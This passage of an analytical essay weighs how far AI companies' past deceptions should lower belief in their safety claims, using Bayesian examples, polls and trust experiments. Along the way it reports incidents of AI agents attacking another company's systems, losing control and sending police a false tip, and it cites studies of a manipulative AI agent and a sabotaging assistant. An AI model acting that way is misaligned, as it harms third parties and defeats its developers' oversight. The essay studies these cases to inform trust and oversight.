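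Federal prosecutors face a similar problem when they decide how much a company's old offences should count against it. The Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations* says that not all past misconduct is equally revealing, and that prosecutors should give the most weight to recent criminal cases and to conduct by the same people or under the same management. They should also ask whether the old and new conduct had the same root cause. They should generally give less weight to criminal cases resolved more than ten years before the new conduct, and to civil or regulatory cases resolved more than five years before it.

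Suppose that a marketing contractor invented a customer testimonial for an AI developer six years ago, under a chief executive who has since left. By the prosecutors' standards, this is almost worthless as evidence about the developer's test network today. If the current chief executive had falsely told investors last year that outside experts had approved a model, that lie would be stronger evidence, because it was recent, it was about safety, and the person who told it is still in charge.

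Large companies also employ many people, and some of them will behave badly wherever they work. Soltes (2019), in *The Frequency of Corporate Misconduct*, examined the confidential records of several large multinational firms. On average, each firm's own investigators confirmed more than two cases of financial misconduct a week. If well-run firms have that many cases, the public can learn very little about a firm from news of one more, and can learn more from what managers did when they found out. The Department of Justice likewise treats the conduct of management as the most important sign of how widespread wrongdoing is, and warns prosecutors against charging a company that has a good compliance programme over one rogue employee.

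Some people object more broadly that a company has no character from which to infer anything. Clark (2024) argues in a philosophy thesis that organisations can themselves meet the conditions for being trustworthy. A listener can leave that question open if a company's leaders affect how it behaves. Biggerstaff and colleagues found that firms manipulated their earnings more after a suspect chief executive arrived, mainly when the firm had hired from outside. Some boards may already have wanted more aggressive accounting and hired someone who would provide it. Even then, their choice of leader would be a clue to how the company would behave.

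### When the failure is one of competence

A defender of OpenAI could fairly object that the unknown flaw in its test environment is evidence of incompetence, not dishonesty, and so does not belong in an argument about deception.

The objection is correct, but it does not help the safety claim much, because a believable claim needs competence as well as integrity. *A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies*, a paper that simulates how voters respond to politicians, uses a model of credibility with the same two parts, the speaker's ability to give accurate information and the intention to give it. Suppose a listener is 90% sure that a company is sincere and 60% sure that its staff could tell whether a safeguard worked. If those two judgements are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%.

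People draw different conclusions from dishonesty and incompetence. Ferrin and colleagues explain that people expect someone honest to refrain from lying even when a lie would benefit them, whereas a dishonest person may tell the truth whenever it is convenient. One lie therefore seems to reveal a lot about a person's honesty. Skilled people sometimes fail, but unskilled people rarely succeed at something difficult, so a success reveals more about competence than a failure does, and one failure is easy to forgive.

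That forgiveness makes sense for a surgeon who loses one patient in a thousand difficult operations, but less sense for a test environment holding a model that can attack other people's computers, because the model may do the damage if it escapes even once.

It is also hard to tell incompetence from neglect. OpenAI admitted that it had not tested for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, before releasing the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. According to *Moral hazard*, such a test costs less than $10 in computing power. OpenAI had the skill to run it, so the omission looks like a matter of priorities. That counts against the company's next assurance even if nobody lied.

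Whether a company was incompetent or dishonest matters most for what it should do next. If it made an honest mistake, it can publish a diagnosis and a repair, and readers have some reason to believe both. But readers need someone else to check the repair if the company reporting it has deceived them.

### What outsiders can check

The premise that outsiders cannot check a safety claim is true only of some claims. When people can test a claim themselves, as with ChatGPT's age checks, the company's record hardly matters, because the result is much better evidence. When they cannot, they must judge the claim by what they know about the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that users, investors, insurers and policymakers need reliable ways to confirm that promised safeguards exist, so that they do not have to rely on companies "grading their own homework". The paper proposes outside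 auditors with deep access to companies' unpublished information.

Some misconduct matters, even when it involves no false statement, because it silences some of the people best able to say whether a company's statements are true. A post summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF* alleges that Anthropic used concealed clauses in severance agreements to stop former employees from criticising it, and backed off only after the public criticised OpenAI for a similar practice. Anthropic said in 2024 that it would not enforce such clauses against anyone who raised safety concerns.

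### How far belief should fall

Bayes' rule is a formula for changing a belief in response to evidence. The figures in this example are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones for AI companies.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies that all claim to apply certain safeguards, 700 are careful and apply them, and 300 are careless and do not. Someone who knows nothing else about one of these companies should be 70% confident that it applies the safeguards.

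Now suppose that 10% of the careful companies and 30% of the careless ones have a proven deception on their record. That makes 70 careful companies and 90 careless ones. If the company in question is among these 160, the chance that it is careful is 70 out of 160, or about 44%.

The same calculation is shorter with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the rule in this form:

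new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. The odds that the company was careful began at 7 to 3. A careful company was a third as likely as a careless one to have deceived someone, so the odds fall to 7 to 9, which is again a probability of about 44%.

An accusation alone is much weaker evidence, because careful companies attract lawsuits and angry rivals too. Suppose critics accuse 40% of careful companies and 50% of careless ones, so that an accusation is 1.25 times as likely for a careless company. Out of 700 careful companies and 300 careless ones, 280 and 150 would be accused, so the probability that an accused company is careful falls only from 70% to about 65%.

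Good evidence can restore belief in a company. Suppose an outside auditor examines the 160 companies with a proven deception, and passes 90% of the careful ones and 30% of the careless ones. Then 63 careful companies and 27 careless ones pass, so belief in a company that passes returns to 70%. Belief recovers only because most careless companies fail the audit. If the auditor passed every company, belief would stay at 44%.

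| Evidence about the company | How likely it is for a careless company, compared with a careful one | Belief that the company applies its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70% |
| A bare accusation | 1.25 times as likely | about 65% |
| A proven deception | 3 times as likely | about 44% |
| A proven deception, then a favourable audit | 3 times as likely, then a third as likely | 70% |
| A deception hardly ever found in careful companies | 10 times as likely | about 19% |

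The likelihood ratio determines how far belief should fall, and shocking conduct does not always have a high ratio. If careful and careless companies are equally likely to pirate books, news of piracy should leave a 70% belief in a company's safeguards unchanged. A lie about a safety test would probably have a high ratio even if it attracted little attention, because a company that runs its tests properly has little reason to lie about them.

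The conclusion also depends on the starting point. A proven deception with the same ratio of three lowers one person's confidence from 95% to about 86%, and another's from 25% to 10%. Both have reasoned correctly, but they still disagree about whether to believe the company.

Several accusations together can greatly lower belief, but only if they are independent. Ten independent accusations, each with a ratio of 1.25, would lower belief from 70% to about 20%. If all ten came from the same newspaper article, they would lower it little more than one would. The eight states that sued OpenAI on the same day made similar allegations, so they should count for far less than eight independent accusers.

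Failures that every developer suffers are another special case. In their complaint against five developers, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs cite news reports that several of the developers were investigating thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar losses of control. They cite one report that an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. If such failures are equally common at careful and careless developers, they don't help distinguish between the two. But they might show that even careful developers cannot control their models, which is a reason to believe every developer's claims about control a little less.

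### Claims that any company would make

A safety claim is evidence of safety only if the company is more likely to make it when it is true. If a company would say "we take safety seriously" whether or not it did, the likelihood ratio is one, and the statement should change nobody's mind. A scandal can't reduce that statement's value as evidence, because it had none to begin with.

Amodei has made a similar point about his industry's promises. In August 2026 remarks quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), he said that talk of AI curing cancer had become a cliché and that most people thought it deceptive. In his view, only "actually curing cancer" would win back trust. A company can promise a cure whether or not it is close to having one.

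A more specific claim, such as that a test network has no route to the internet, starts with more credibility. An honest company would not make it if it were false, and even a fairly dishonest one might fear being found out. Suppose that before hearing the claim, a listener thinks it has a 50% chance of being true. The listener expects the company to make the claim for certain if it is true, and 20% of the time if it is false. The company is then five times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false, so hearing it should raise the listener's belief to about 83%.

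If the company is later caught lying about something similar, the listener might raise that 20% to 60%. The claim would then lift belief only from 50% to about 63%. If the listener decides that the company would claim to have a sealed network whether or not it had one, belief returns to the original 50%.

### Disbelieved claims and false claims

Belief stops at 50% in that case because a worthless assurance is no evidence either way. To go lower, the listener would need a separate reason to think the network has a hole in it. A deception can provide one if it is also a sign of carelessness, as in the example of the 1,000 companies.

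People often go further than this and treat an unreliable source's word as evidence for the opposite. Collins and colleagues asked 99 people to rate how convincing various claims were on a scale from 0 to 10, then again after learning who had made them. In one scenario, Michael recommends a cough remedy. Some participants read that he was a clinical nurse specialist, and others that he was a drug addict. Reliable sources raised the ratings by an average of 1.84 points. Unreliable sources lowered them by 0.72 points, although the participants had learned nothing new about the claims. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 79 people, mostly in North America, unreliable sources lowered the ratings by 1.73 points.

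It is sometimes sensible to treat a dishonest speaker's claim as evidence that the claim is false. A used-car dealer who wants to get rid of the worse of two cars may recommend it, so a buyer could do well to choose the other one. But an AI company gains from calling its safeguards effective whether or not they are. It has no reason to say so more often when the safeguards fail, so its claim is not evidence that they have failed.

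In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill advises people to judge particular claims and commitments on evidence of the speaker's honesty, competence, reliability and motives, instead of adopting a general attitude of trust or suspicion. She points out that misplaced mistrust also does harm. Some parents in Britain and Germany refused the MMR vaccine because they wrongly believed it was more dangerous than measles, and so put their own and other people's children at risk.

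Parents who no longer believe what OpenAI says about its parental controls could make a similar mistake by leaving the controls switched off. They do have good reason to keep a closer eye on what their child does with ChatGPT.

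## What polls show about trust in AI companies

Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies, and did before most of the current lawsuits began. It is much harder to tell whether misconduct has increased that distrust, because pollsters rarely ask the same question before and after a scandal. They also hardly ever ask whether people believe a particular safety claim.

### What people say they distrust

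In late September 2026, 74% of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3% had a lot, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) gives the sample as 1,202 adults. The question did not specify what the leaders were being trusted to do. A respondent who thinks these leaders tell the truth about safety but want to automate her job could reasonably have answered "none at all".

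Other questions are about what AI produces. An earlier release under the same title, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found in March that 21% of adults trusted information from AI most or almost all of the time. Someone who has seen a chatbot cite a book that doesn't exist might report low trust without having any opinion of the company behind it. This could also be true of the 58% who told YouGov (2026) in February that they did not trust AI much or at all.

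The best surveys on companies measure whether people trust them to behave responsibly. In Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), 59% of adults had little or no confidence in American companies to "develop and use AI responsibly", and 67% had little or none in the government to regulate AI effectively. Pew surveyed 5,119 people in February, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*. "Develop and use" covers a bank with a chatbot on its website as well as OpenAI. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% trusted "businesses" to use AI responsibly, which is an even broader category because most businesses have never trained a model.

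Pollsters ask about honesty less often. The polling company Morning Consult asked 1,048 adults on May 6 which statements about American AI companies they agreed with. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) states that 12% agreed that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, and 13% that the companies are upfront about their products' limitations and risks. These figures are weaker evidence of distrust than they seem. Only 28% agreed that people who are not trustworthy run the companies, so at least 60% endorsed neither view of the leaders.

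YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026) asked Americans about honesty more directly on November 13. But the words "in general" encourage people to average everything they know about a leader, including things unrelated to safety. In *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (2026), Will Johnson writes that most voters do not trust AI leaders to make decisions in society's best interests. This is a different kind of distrust, because voters could feel it toward an executive who has never lied.

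The poll question closest to asking about trust in safety claims comes from Britain. In September, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) asked about companies' ability to control their models and stop people from using them to hack confidential data. The question is mainly about competence, so someone could answer "none" and still think every company had been honest. In the United States, the nearest equivalent is Morning Consult's finding that 33% of adults think AI companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about risk.

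A pollster could measure belief in safety claims by reading out a real one, such as OpenAI's statement that its hacking tests ran in a highly isolated environment, and asking respondents how likely it is to be true. Asking about a similar claim from a hospital or airline would show how much of the doubt was specific to AI.

| What people judged | Pollster and dates in 2026 | US adults | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
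| Information from AI | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 19–23 | 1,397 | 21% trust it most or almost all of the time |
| Companies' responsibility in developing and using AI | Pew Research Center, February 17–23 | 5,119 | 59% have little or no confidence |
| Businesses' responsibility in using AI | Gallup, May 4–11 | 3,270 | 27% have a lot of trust or some |
| Leaders of AI companies | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 24–27 | 1,202 | 74% have little or no trust |
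| Leaders' credibility | Laughlin, May 6 | 1,048 | 12% call them generally credible and trustworthy |
| Companies' openness about risks | Laughlin, May 6 | 1,048 | 13% call them upfront; 33% say they dismiss or downplay concerns |

### People with no opinion

Poll results depend heavily on how pollsters treat the many people who have never thought about these companies. Euronews (2026) reported in August that about 75% of respondents to one poll distrusted Amodei of Anthropic. TechSpot reported that 24% trusted him, apparently in the same poll, which leaves almost nobody undecided. But when Morning Consult asked Americans that spring whether they trusted Anthropic to do the right thing, and offered "no opinion" as an answer, 73% chose it. Many of the people counted as distrusting Amodei have probably never heard of him.

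Fame may also explain why Altman did better than Amodei in that poll, three months after former colleagues had criticised Altman's honesty under oath.

OpenAI looks fairly popular when people can decline to answer. In March and April, Morning Consult found that 32% of adults trusted it, 23% did not, and 44% had no opinion. Its net trust, the share who trust it minus the share who don't, was about +9, and ChatGPT's was +18. Morning Consult also asked which organisations people trusted to use AI responsibly. On that question, AI companies as a group scored −14, which was still better than the federal government's −28. The same report can therefore be accurately cited to show that Americans trust OpenAI or that they distrust AI companies.

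Poll results also depend on how pollsters recruit respondents. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys of attitudes to AI. He excludes surveys that rely on online volunteers, citing one volunteer poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac sample at random. Morning Consult and YouGov rely mostly on volunteers, so their exact percentages deserve less weight, though changes over time in the same survey can still be informative.

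### Distrust before the scandals

In July 2023, 82% of American voters said they did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll*. YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a cautious approach to AI. This was before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and before any state sued the company over ChatGPT's safety. The difference between this 82% and Quinnipiac's 74% does not show that trust has improved, because many people who trust a company would still not want it to write its own rules.

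Pew asked its question in 2024 and again in February 2026, and 59% lacked confidence in companies both times. Gallup found that trust in businesses' use of AI rose for two years, then fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in May 2026, still above its 2023 and 2024 levels.

Morning Consult tracks opinion most closely because it surveys people daily. Average net trust in ten AI brands rose from about 6 at the start of 2025 to about 12 that October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Trust was therefore still rising when Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 and when Anthropic settled the piracy suit brought by authors that September. The fall began before any of the state lawsuits.

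### Before and after the events of 2026

Even if opinion doesn't change at all, two polls will usually differ a little because they reach different people. Suppose that 30% of the public trusts AI companies, and that a pollster questions 1,000 randomly chosen people before a scandal and another 1,000 after it. In 95% of such pairs, the two results will differ by less than

1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.04

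or four percentage points. A smaller change than that may be chance. Real polls are less precise than this because pollsters have to give some answers extra weight to match the population.

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed about 1,300 adults before and after the May 2026 verdict in *Musk v. OpenAI*. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports both rounds, the first in February and March and the second in June and July, after Florida had also sued. Of those surveyed, 1,241 took part in both rounds. The share who expected AI's impact on the country to be negative went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error of about five points. Annenberg did not ask about AI companies, so trust in them could have changed without showing up in the results. But the survey could detect a large shift in opinion, since opposition to new data centres nearby rose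 from 49% to 61% over the same months.

Quinnipiac surveyed adults in March, before the verdict, Florida's suit and the attack on Hugging Face, and again in September, after all three. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was essentially unchanged, at 55% in March and 53% in September. This question, too, was about AI rather than the companies. Quinnipiac published no earlier figure for trust in AI leaders, so it is unclear whether the 74% was unusually high.

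Opinion of AI even seems to have improved for a while after the attack. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably in September, but 46% favourably and 45% unfavourably in the first days of October. Eight states sued OpenAI later that month, and California sued in November. No pollster appears to have published results for the same question about trust in AI companies from both before and after those suits.

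### Company by company

If misconduct lowered trust, the accused companies should lose more of it than their rivals. Morning Consult's figures for April 2025 to April 2026 don't clearly show this.

| Brand | Change in net trust, in points |
|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | +6.0 |
| Anthropic | +1.4 |
| OpenAI | −2.2 |
| Meta AI | −5.0 |
| Perplexity | −5.4 |
| xAI | −5.5 |

OpenAI's net trust fell by 2.2 points, less than that of Perplexity, a search company that hardly features in the disputes over safety claims. OpenAI's fall could be due to chance even if 5,000 people had answered each time, because net trust depends on two shares that both vary from sample to sample. Anthropic's score rose slightly in the year of its piracy settlement, and Gemini's rose although Google had been late with its safety documents. Probably few people have heard of those documents, and most of the allegations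 against OpenAI came after April 2026. Morning Consult could still provide a good test by publishing its daily survey figures for OpenAI and Gemini from the weeks around the Hugging Face attack.

Results from other countries are also hard to explain by scandal. Over the same year, ChatGPT's net trust fell slightly in the United States and by 6.5 points in Australia, but rose by 4.5 points in Germany, 4.6 in Britain and 9.9 in India. By the end of that year, it ranged from +3 in Canada to +80 in Nigeria. OpenAI was the same company everywhere, so its conduct alone cannot account for these differences, although people in different countries may have heard different things about the company.

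Hale (2026) reports in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that about three in five Britons view AI companies negatively, even though more Britons trust ChatGPT than distrust it. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that they dislike tobacco and gambling firms far more.

### Other reasons for a fall

When trust drops after a scandal, people naturally blame the scandal, but several other things were changing in the same months.

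The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Gallup's results for adults under 30 suggest that this expectation is connected to falling trust. In one year, the share who expected AI to cut jobs rose from 62% to 75%, while the share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%. Young people who can't find work may stop trusting AI companies without having read about any of the lawsuits.

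Partisan attitudes also changed, and Pew's overall figure stayed at 59% because opposite shifts among Republicans and Democrats cancelled out. The share with little or no confidence in companies fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports an even sharper reversal in confidence that AI will act in the public interest. Democrats' confidence fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% in the summer of 2026, while Republicans' rose from 45% to 56%. John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, told Axios (2026) that the reputations of AI firms other than Anthropic had all "shifted to the right". News of dishonesty would not obviously make Republicans trust the companies more. But party can't be the whole explanation, since Gallup found that trust fell most among Republicans, from 41%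 to 35%.

Scandals also tend to coincide with a lot of other news. Morning Consult notes that trust began to fall amid reports of layoffs, deepfakes, and chatbots that had harmed users' mental health or privacy. Only some of those reports concern possible misconduct, and a monthly average cannot separate their effect on trust from that of the others.

Trust that is already low has little room to fall. Only 5% of Americans told Quinnipiac in April 2025 that the people leading AI development represented their interests, and the figure was the same in March 2026. The share who said those people did not represent them rose from 37% to 47%, mostly because fewer people said they didn't know enough to answer. The 45% of adults who had no trust at all in AI leaders by September could not give a lower answer after another scandal, even if their opinion of those leaders worsened.

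These polls do not rule out an effect from misconduct. The scandals might have lowered trust by a few points while something else raised it by as much, and a national poll would show no change. A better study would question the same people before and after a scandal, ask about the accused company and a rival, and record who had heard the news.

### Support for outside checks

Polls show support for oversight of AI companies much more clearly than they show a trend in trust. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of adults wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. In addition, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Rutgers found that majorities of both Democrats (62%) and Republicans (57%) wanted strict regulation of AI.

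People can easily favour independent standards when a poll question doesn't say who would set them. In the poll Euronews covered, only 36% thought an independent expert body should make the rules for AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compilation of data on AI, reports that only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest figure in any country surveyed, against a global average of 54%. In Quinnipiac's poll, 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, but respondents did not have to choose between that and safety.

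Outside checks might restore some trust. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, an online survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026, found that 72% supported slowing or pausing development to evaluate each new model more carefully, and 55% of all respondents said a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models. However, people are poor at predicting their own reactions, and the respondents were online volunteers.

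### Using what they distrust

Distrust has not stopped Americans from using AI. Pew found that 49% used chatbots in February 2026, up from about a third in 2024. In Morning Consult's figures, chatbot use kept rising after trust began to fall. In the Annenberg survey, however, the share of adults who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21% between its two rounds.

People have good reasons to use a product from a company they don't trust. Among employed Americans, 31% told Rutgers that their job required it. Others can limit the danger by asking only for things they can check, such as a recipe or a draft of a letter. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on a loan, a job application or a prisoner's parole. Heavy use isn't a sign of satisfaction, since 78% of daily users in the Just Capital survey supported a slowdown, a larger share than among the public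 as a whole.

Distrust seems to affect what people want the government to do more than what they do themselves, but its effect on what they want from government may also be weak. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Local opposition to data centres is stronger, but in a March Quinnipiac poll, opponents most often cited the cost of electricity as their reason.

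An AI company that loses the public's trust may therefore lose few customers. If so, it has little commercial reason to be more careful about what it says on safety.

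## What experiments and earlier scandals show about lost trust

Experiments can isolate the effect of misconduct on trust, which national polls cannot do. Researchers tell one randomly chosen group that a company lied and another that the same company told the truth, then compare how much each group trusts it. Layoffs, party politics and other news should affect both groups equally.

Few researchers have tested experimentally how dishonesty by AI companies affects trust in them. Most experiments on trust in AI vary what a chatbot or robot does and leave out the company that made it. None appears to have varied whether a developer's safety claim was true and then measured how much people believed its next one.

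### Experiments on companies and chatbots

The closest study concerns a company that uses AI rather than one that develops it. In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) asked 401 Americans to imagine dealing with PWXL, a fictitious health insurer whose policy covered less than they had hoped. PWXL said either that it used AI or that it did not, and on the next screen participants learned whether the claim was true. They then rated the company and said how likely they were to renew.

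Falsely claiming to use AI did the insurer PWXL no measurable harm compared with claiming it truthfully. But people judged PWXL more harshly when it falsely denied using AI than when it truthfully said it used none, and a feeling of betrayal accounted for the difference. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that consumers expect companies to boast about AI but suspect something sinister when a company hides it.

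The health insurance setting may have exaggerated the effect. American insurers have been accused of using algorithms to refuse treatment, so participants with poor cover could easily have blamed the hidden AI for it. If the pattern holds elsewhere, though, a company that exaggerates its AI will lose less goodwill than one that hides something its customers would dislike, such as a danger.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested how people react when they find out that an AI is deceiving them. About 480 people dealt with an AI agent that used manipulative tactics, and half of them saw disclosures that exposed the tactics. Those who saw the disclosures trusted the agent's good intentions less by 0.84 standard deviations, which psychologists would call a large effect. Their opinion of its ethics fell by about as much, but their opinion of its competence fell by only 0.52. General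 trust in AI declined in both groups during the study. The final questions came after a debriefing, so the explanation given there may have affected people's answers as much as the agent's behaviour did.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested whether one AI's wrongdoing makes people think worse of other AIs. In the first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person. The assistant either did its job normally or installed malicious software on the company's equipment to have an excuse for falling behind, and its colleagues got into trouble. A second experiment, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs and humans in general. The table shows how readily participants thought each group would act immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7.

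| Group that participants rated | After the assistant worked normally | After the assistant sabotaged the work |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

One bad AI lowered people's opinion of all AIs, whereas one bad human did not significantly change their opinion of humanity. Manoli and colleagues suggest this is because people see AIs as much alike and humans as varied. They also describe 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues, with more than 3,000 participants, on mistakes in government welfare programmes. In those experiments, too, people generalised more from an AI's failure to other AIs than from an official's failure to other officials.

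These are judgements about machines, made after reading a short story, and nobody checked whether they lasted. Someone who thinks any chatbot might misbehave could still believe Google's account of how it tests its chatbots, and might even trust a company more for admitting that its models sometimes misbehave.

### Whether to apologise or deny

A company accused of wrongdoing has to decide what to say. *Removing the shadow of suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) studied this choice in individuals. Participants watched a recorded job interview with an accountant accused of understating a client's income on a tax return in an earlier job. In some versions, she was accused of not knowing the tax rules well enough, a failure of competence. In others, she was accused of doing it on purpose to please the client, a failure of integrity. She either apologised or denied responsibility.

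An apology restored more trust than a denial when the accusation was about competence, but a denial restored more when it was about integrity. An apology admits guilt and also signals that the person will do better. People readily believe that someone who got the tax rules wrong can learn them, so the signal helps more than the admission hurts. They are less willing to believe that someone who cheated has reformed, so in that case the admission does more harm than the signal does good.

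When evidence of guilt appeared later, denial lost its advantage, and those who had apologised recovered more trust than those who had denied the accusation.

The finding on integrity has held up fairly well. Ferrin and colleagues replicated it in 2007, and also found that refusing to comment worked no better than the less effective of apology and denial. Fuoli et al. tested responses from a company accused of corruption, rather than a person, and found that denial worked better than apology even when the evidence of guilt was strong. This goes further than the 2004 result and somewhat contradicts its warning about later evidence. In both studies the participants had no history with the accused and lost nothing, so a family that had relied on a false assurance might react quite differently.

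Research on machines mostly supports apologising. According to *AI Apology* (2024), a review of this research, systems that accept blame tend to recover more trust than systems that don't, and blaming the user works badly. This fits Kim's result if people regard a robot's mistake as a failure of competence. But these findings are about apologies from the machine, and a company cannot assume that people will treat its chatbot's apology as the company's own. Some of the studies also do not measure trust. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), for example, 162 people chose between apologies from a chatbot. They generally preferred those that explained the error, but for a biased answer they preferred one that acknowledged their feelings.

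One experiment did vary a company's response to an AI failure. In *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025) showed 586 Americans a news story about a fictitious airline's faulty chatbot. The airline always denied responsibility and blamed its customers, but in half of the versions it also expressed sympathy for them. With sympathy, its reputation averaged about 4.3 out of 7, whoever the news story blamed. Without sympathy, the average was 3.96 if the story also blamed customers and 3.46 if it blamed somebody else. Because no version included an apology, the experiment can't show whether one would have worked better than denial. It does suggest that a company can protect its reputation somewhat by expressing sympathy without explaining what went wrong.

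OpenAI has behaved roughly as a company concerned about its reputation should, based on Kim's research. It admitted and explained the fault in its overly flattering GPT-4o update, which looked like a failure of competence, and has disputed allegations of deception. But a guilty company would also deny deceiving anyone, so the denial is little evidence of honesty, even if it reassures people.

Apologies, explanations and promises can also lose their power to restore trust as failures accumulate, according to research cited in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a paper on how robots should recover from mistakes. In another study the paper cites, a robot that broke a promise lost more trust than one that had tried a simpler repair. An AI company that answers each incident with a new safety commitment may face the same problem, because the next failure will break a promise as well as cause harm.

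### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. College students in his study rated how much various pieces of news about a nuclear power plant would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news, such as an official lying to the government, generally had a much stronger effect than good news. One exception was news that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had gained legal authority to shut the plant down, which students said would greatly increase their trust.

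Slovic suggested several reasons why trust is easier to lose than to gain. Accidents and lies are visible events, while safety mostly means that nothing happens. People also tend to find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news, and once they distrust an organisation, they avoid the contact that might change their minds.

Part of the asymmetry may be good reasoning. Suppose that 70% of companies are careful, and that in any year a careful company has a 5% chance of a serious incident and a careless one a 20% chance. By Bayes' rule, an incident should reduce belief that a company is careful from 70% to about 37%. A year without an incident should raise it only to about 73%, because most careless companies have no incident that year either. After one incident, belief would take about eight years without another to return to 70%. These figures are invented, but the asymmetry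 appears whenever failures are rare and more common among careless companies.

Later researchers found the principle too simple. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys about the nuclear power and food industries, in which people's reactions to news depended on how much they already trusted the industry as well as on whether the news was good or bad. Established trust tended to survive new information. *The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception* (2013) treats it as an open question whether trust is asymmetric at all. Slovic's comparison also depends on the events he chose, since an official's lie is a bigger event than a punctual inspection.

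If existing attitudes persist, a scandal should reduce trust most among people who trusted a company without thinking much about it. Most Americans already distrust the leaders of AI companies, so new evidence against them may mainly confirm what people think. For the same reason, a company with a good safety record may have trouble getting credit for it.

### How a group comes to share a reputation

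Spillover is a loss of trust in innocent companies caused by another company's misconduct. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) presents an early mathematical model of how this happens. In the model, outsiders see only part of each group member's record, so they cannot tell whether a company with a clean record has always been honest or has cheated without being caught. They therefore also consider how the rest of the group has behaved.

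Suppose an industry has 100 companies, and outsiders detect half of those that cheat. If 20 cheat, outsiders catch ten, and the other ten are among the 90 companies with clean records, so a company with a clean record has an 11% chance of being a cheat. Now suppose a scandal convinces everyone that 60 companies cheat. Outsiders would then expect 30 of the 70 companies with clean records to be cheats, which raises the chance to 43%. An honest company looks far more suspicious even though it has done nothing new. If outsiders could detect every cheat, a clean record would prove honesty, and the scandal would not make honest companies look worse.

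Tirole's model also explains how a bad reputation can sustain itself. A company that is neither always honest nor always dishonest will give up the gains from cheating only if a clean record earns it enough trust. When outsiders distrust the whole group, a clean record earns little trust, so more members cheat and the distrust becomes justified. New members can suffer for what earlier members did, even long after those members have left.

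### Volkswagen and the other German carmakers

In September 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests. The software turned the pollution controls fully on for the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

*Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) measured how the Volkswagen emissions scandal affected other German carmakers in the United States. It compared the change in their sales with the change at carmakers from other countries over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out any fall in sales shared by all carmakers, such as one caused by a weak economy. The other German companies' annual sales fell by 34.6%, and the estimated amount that buyers were willing to pay for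 their vehicles fell by an average of $2,057.

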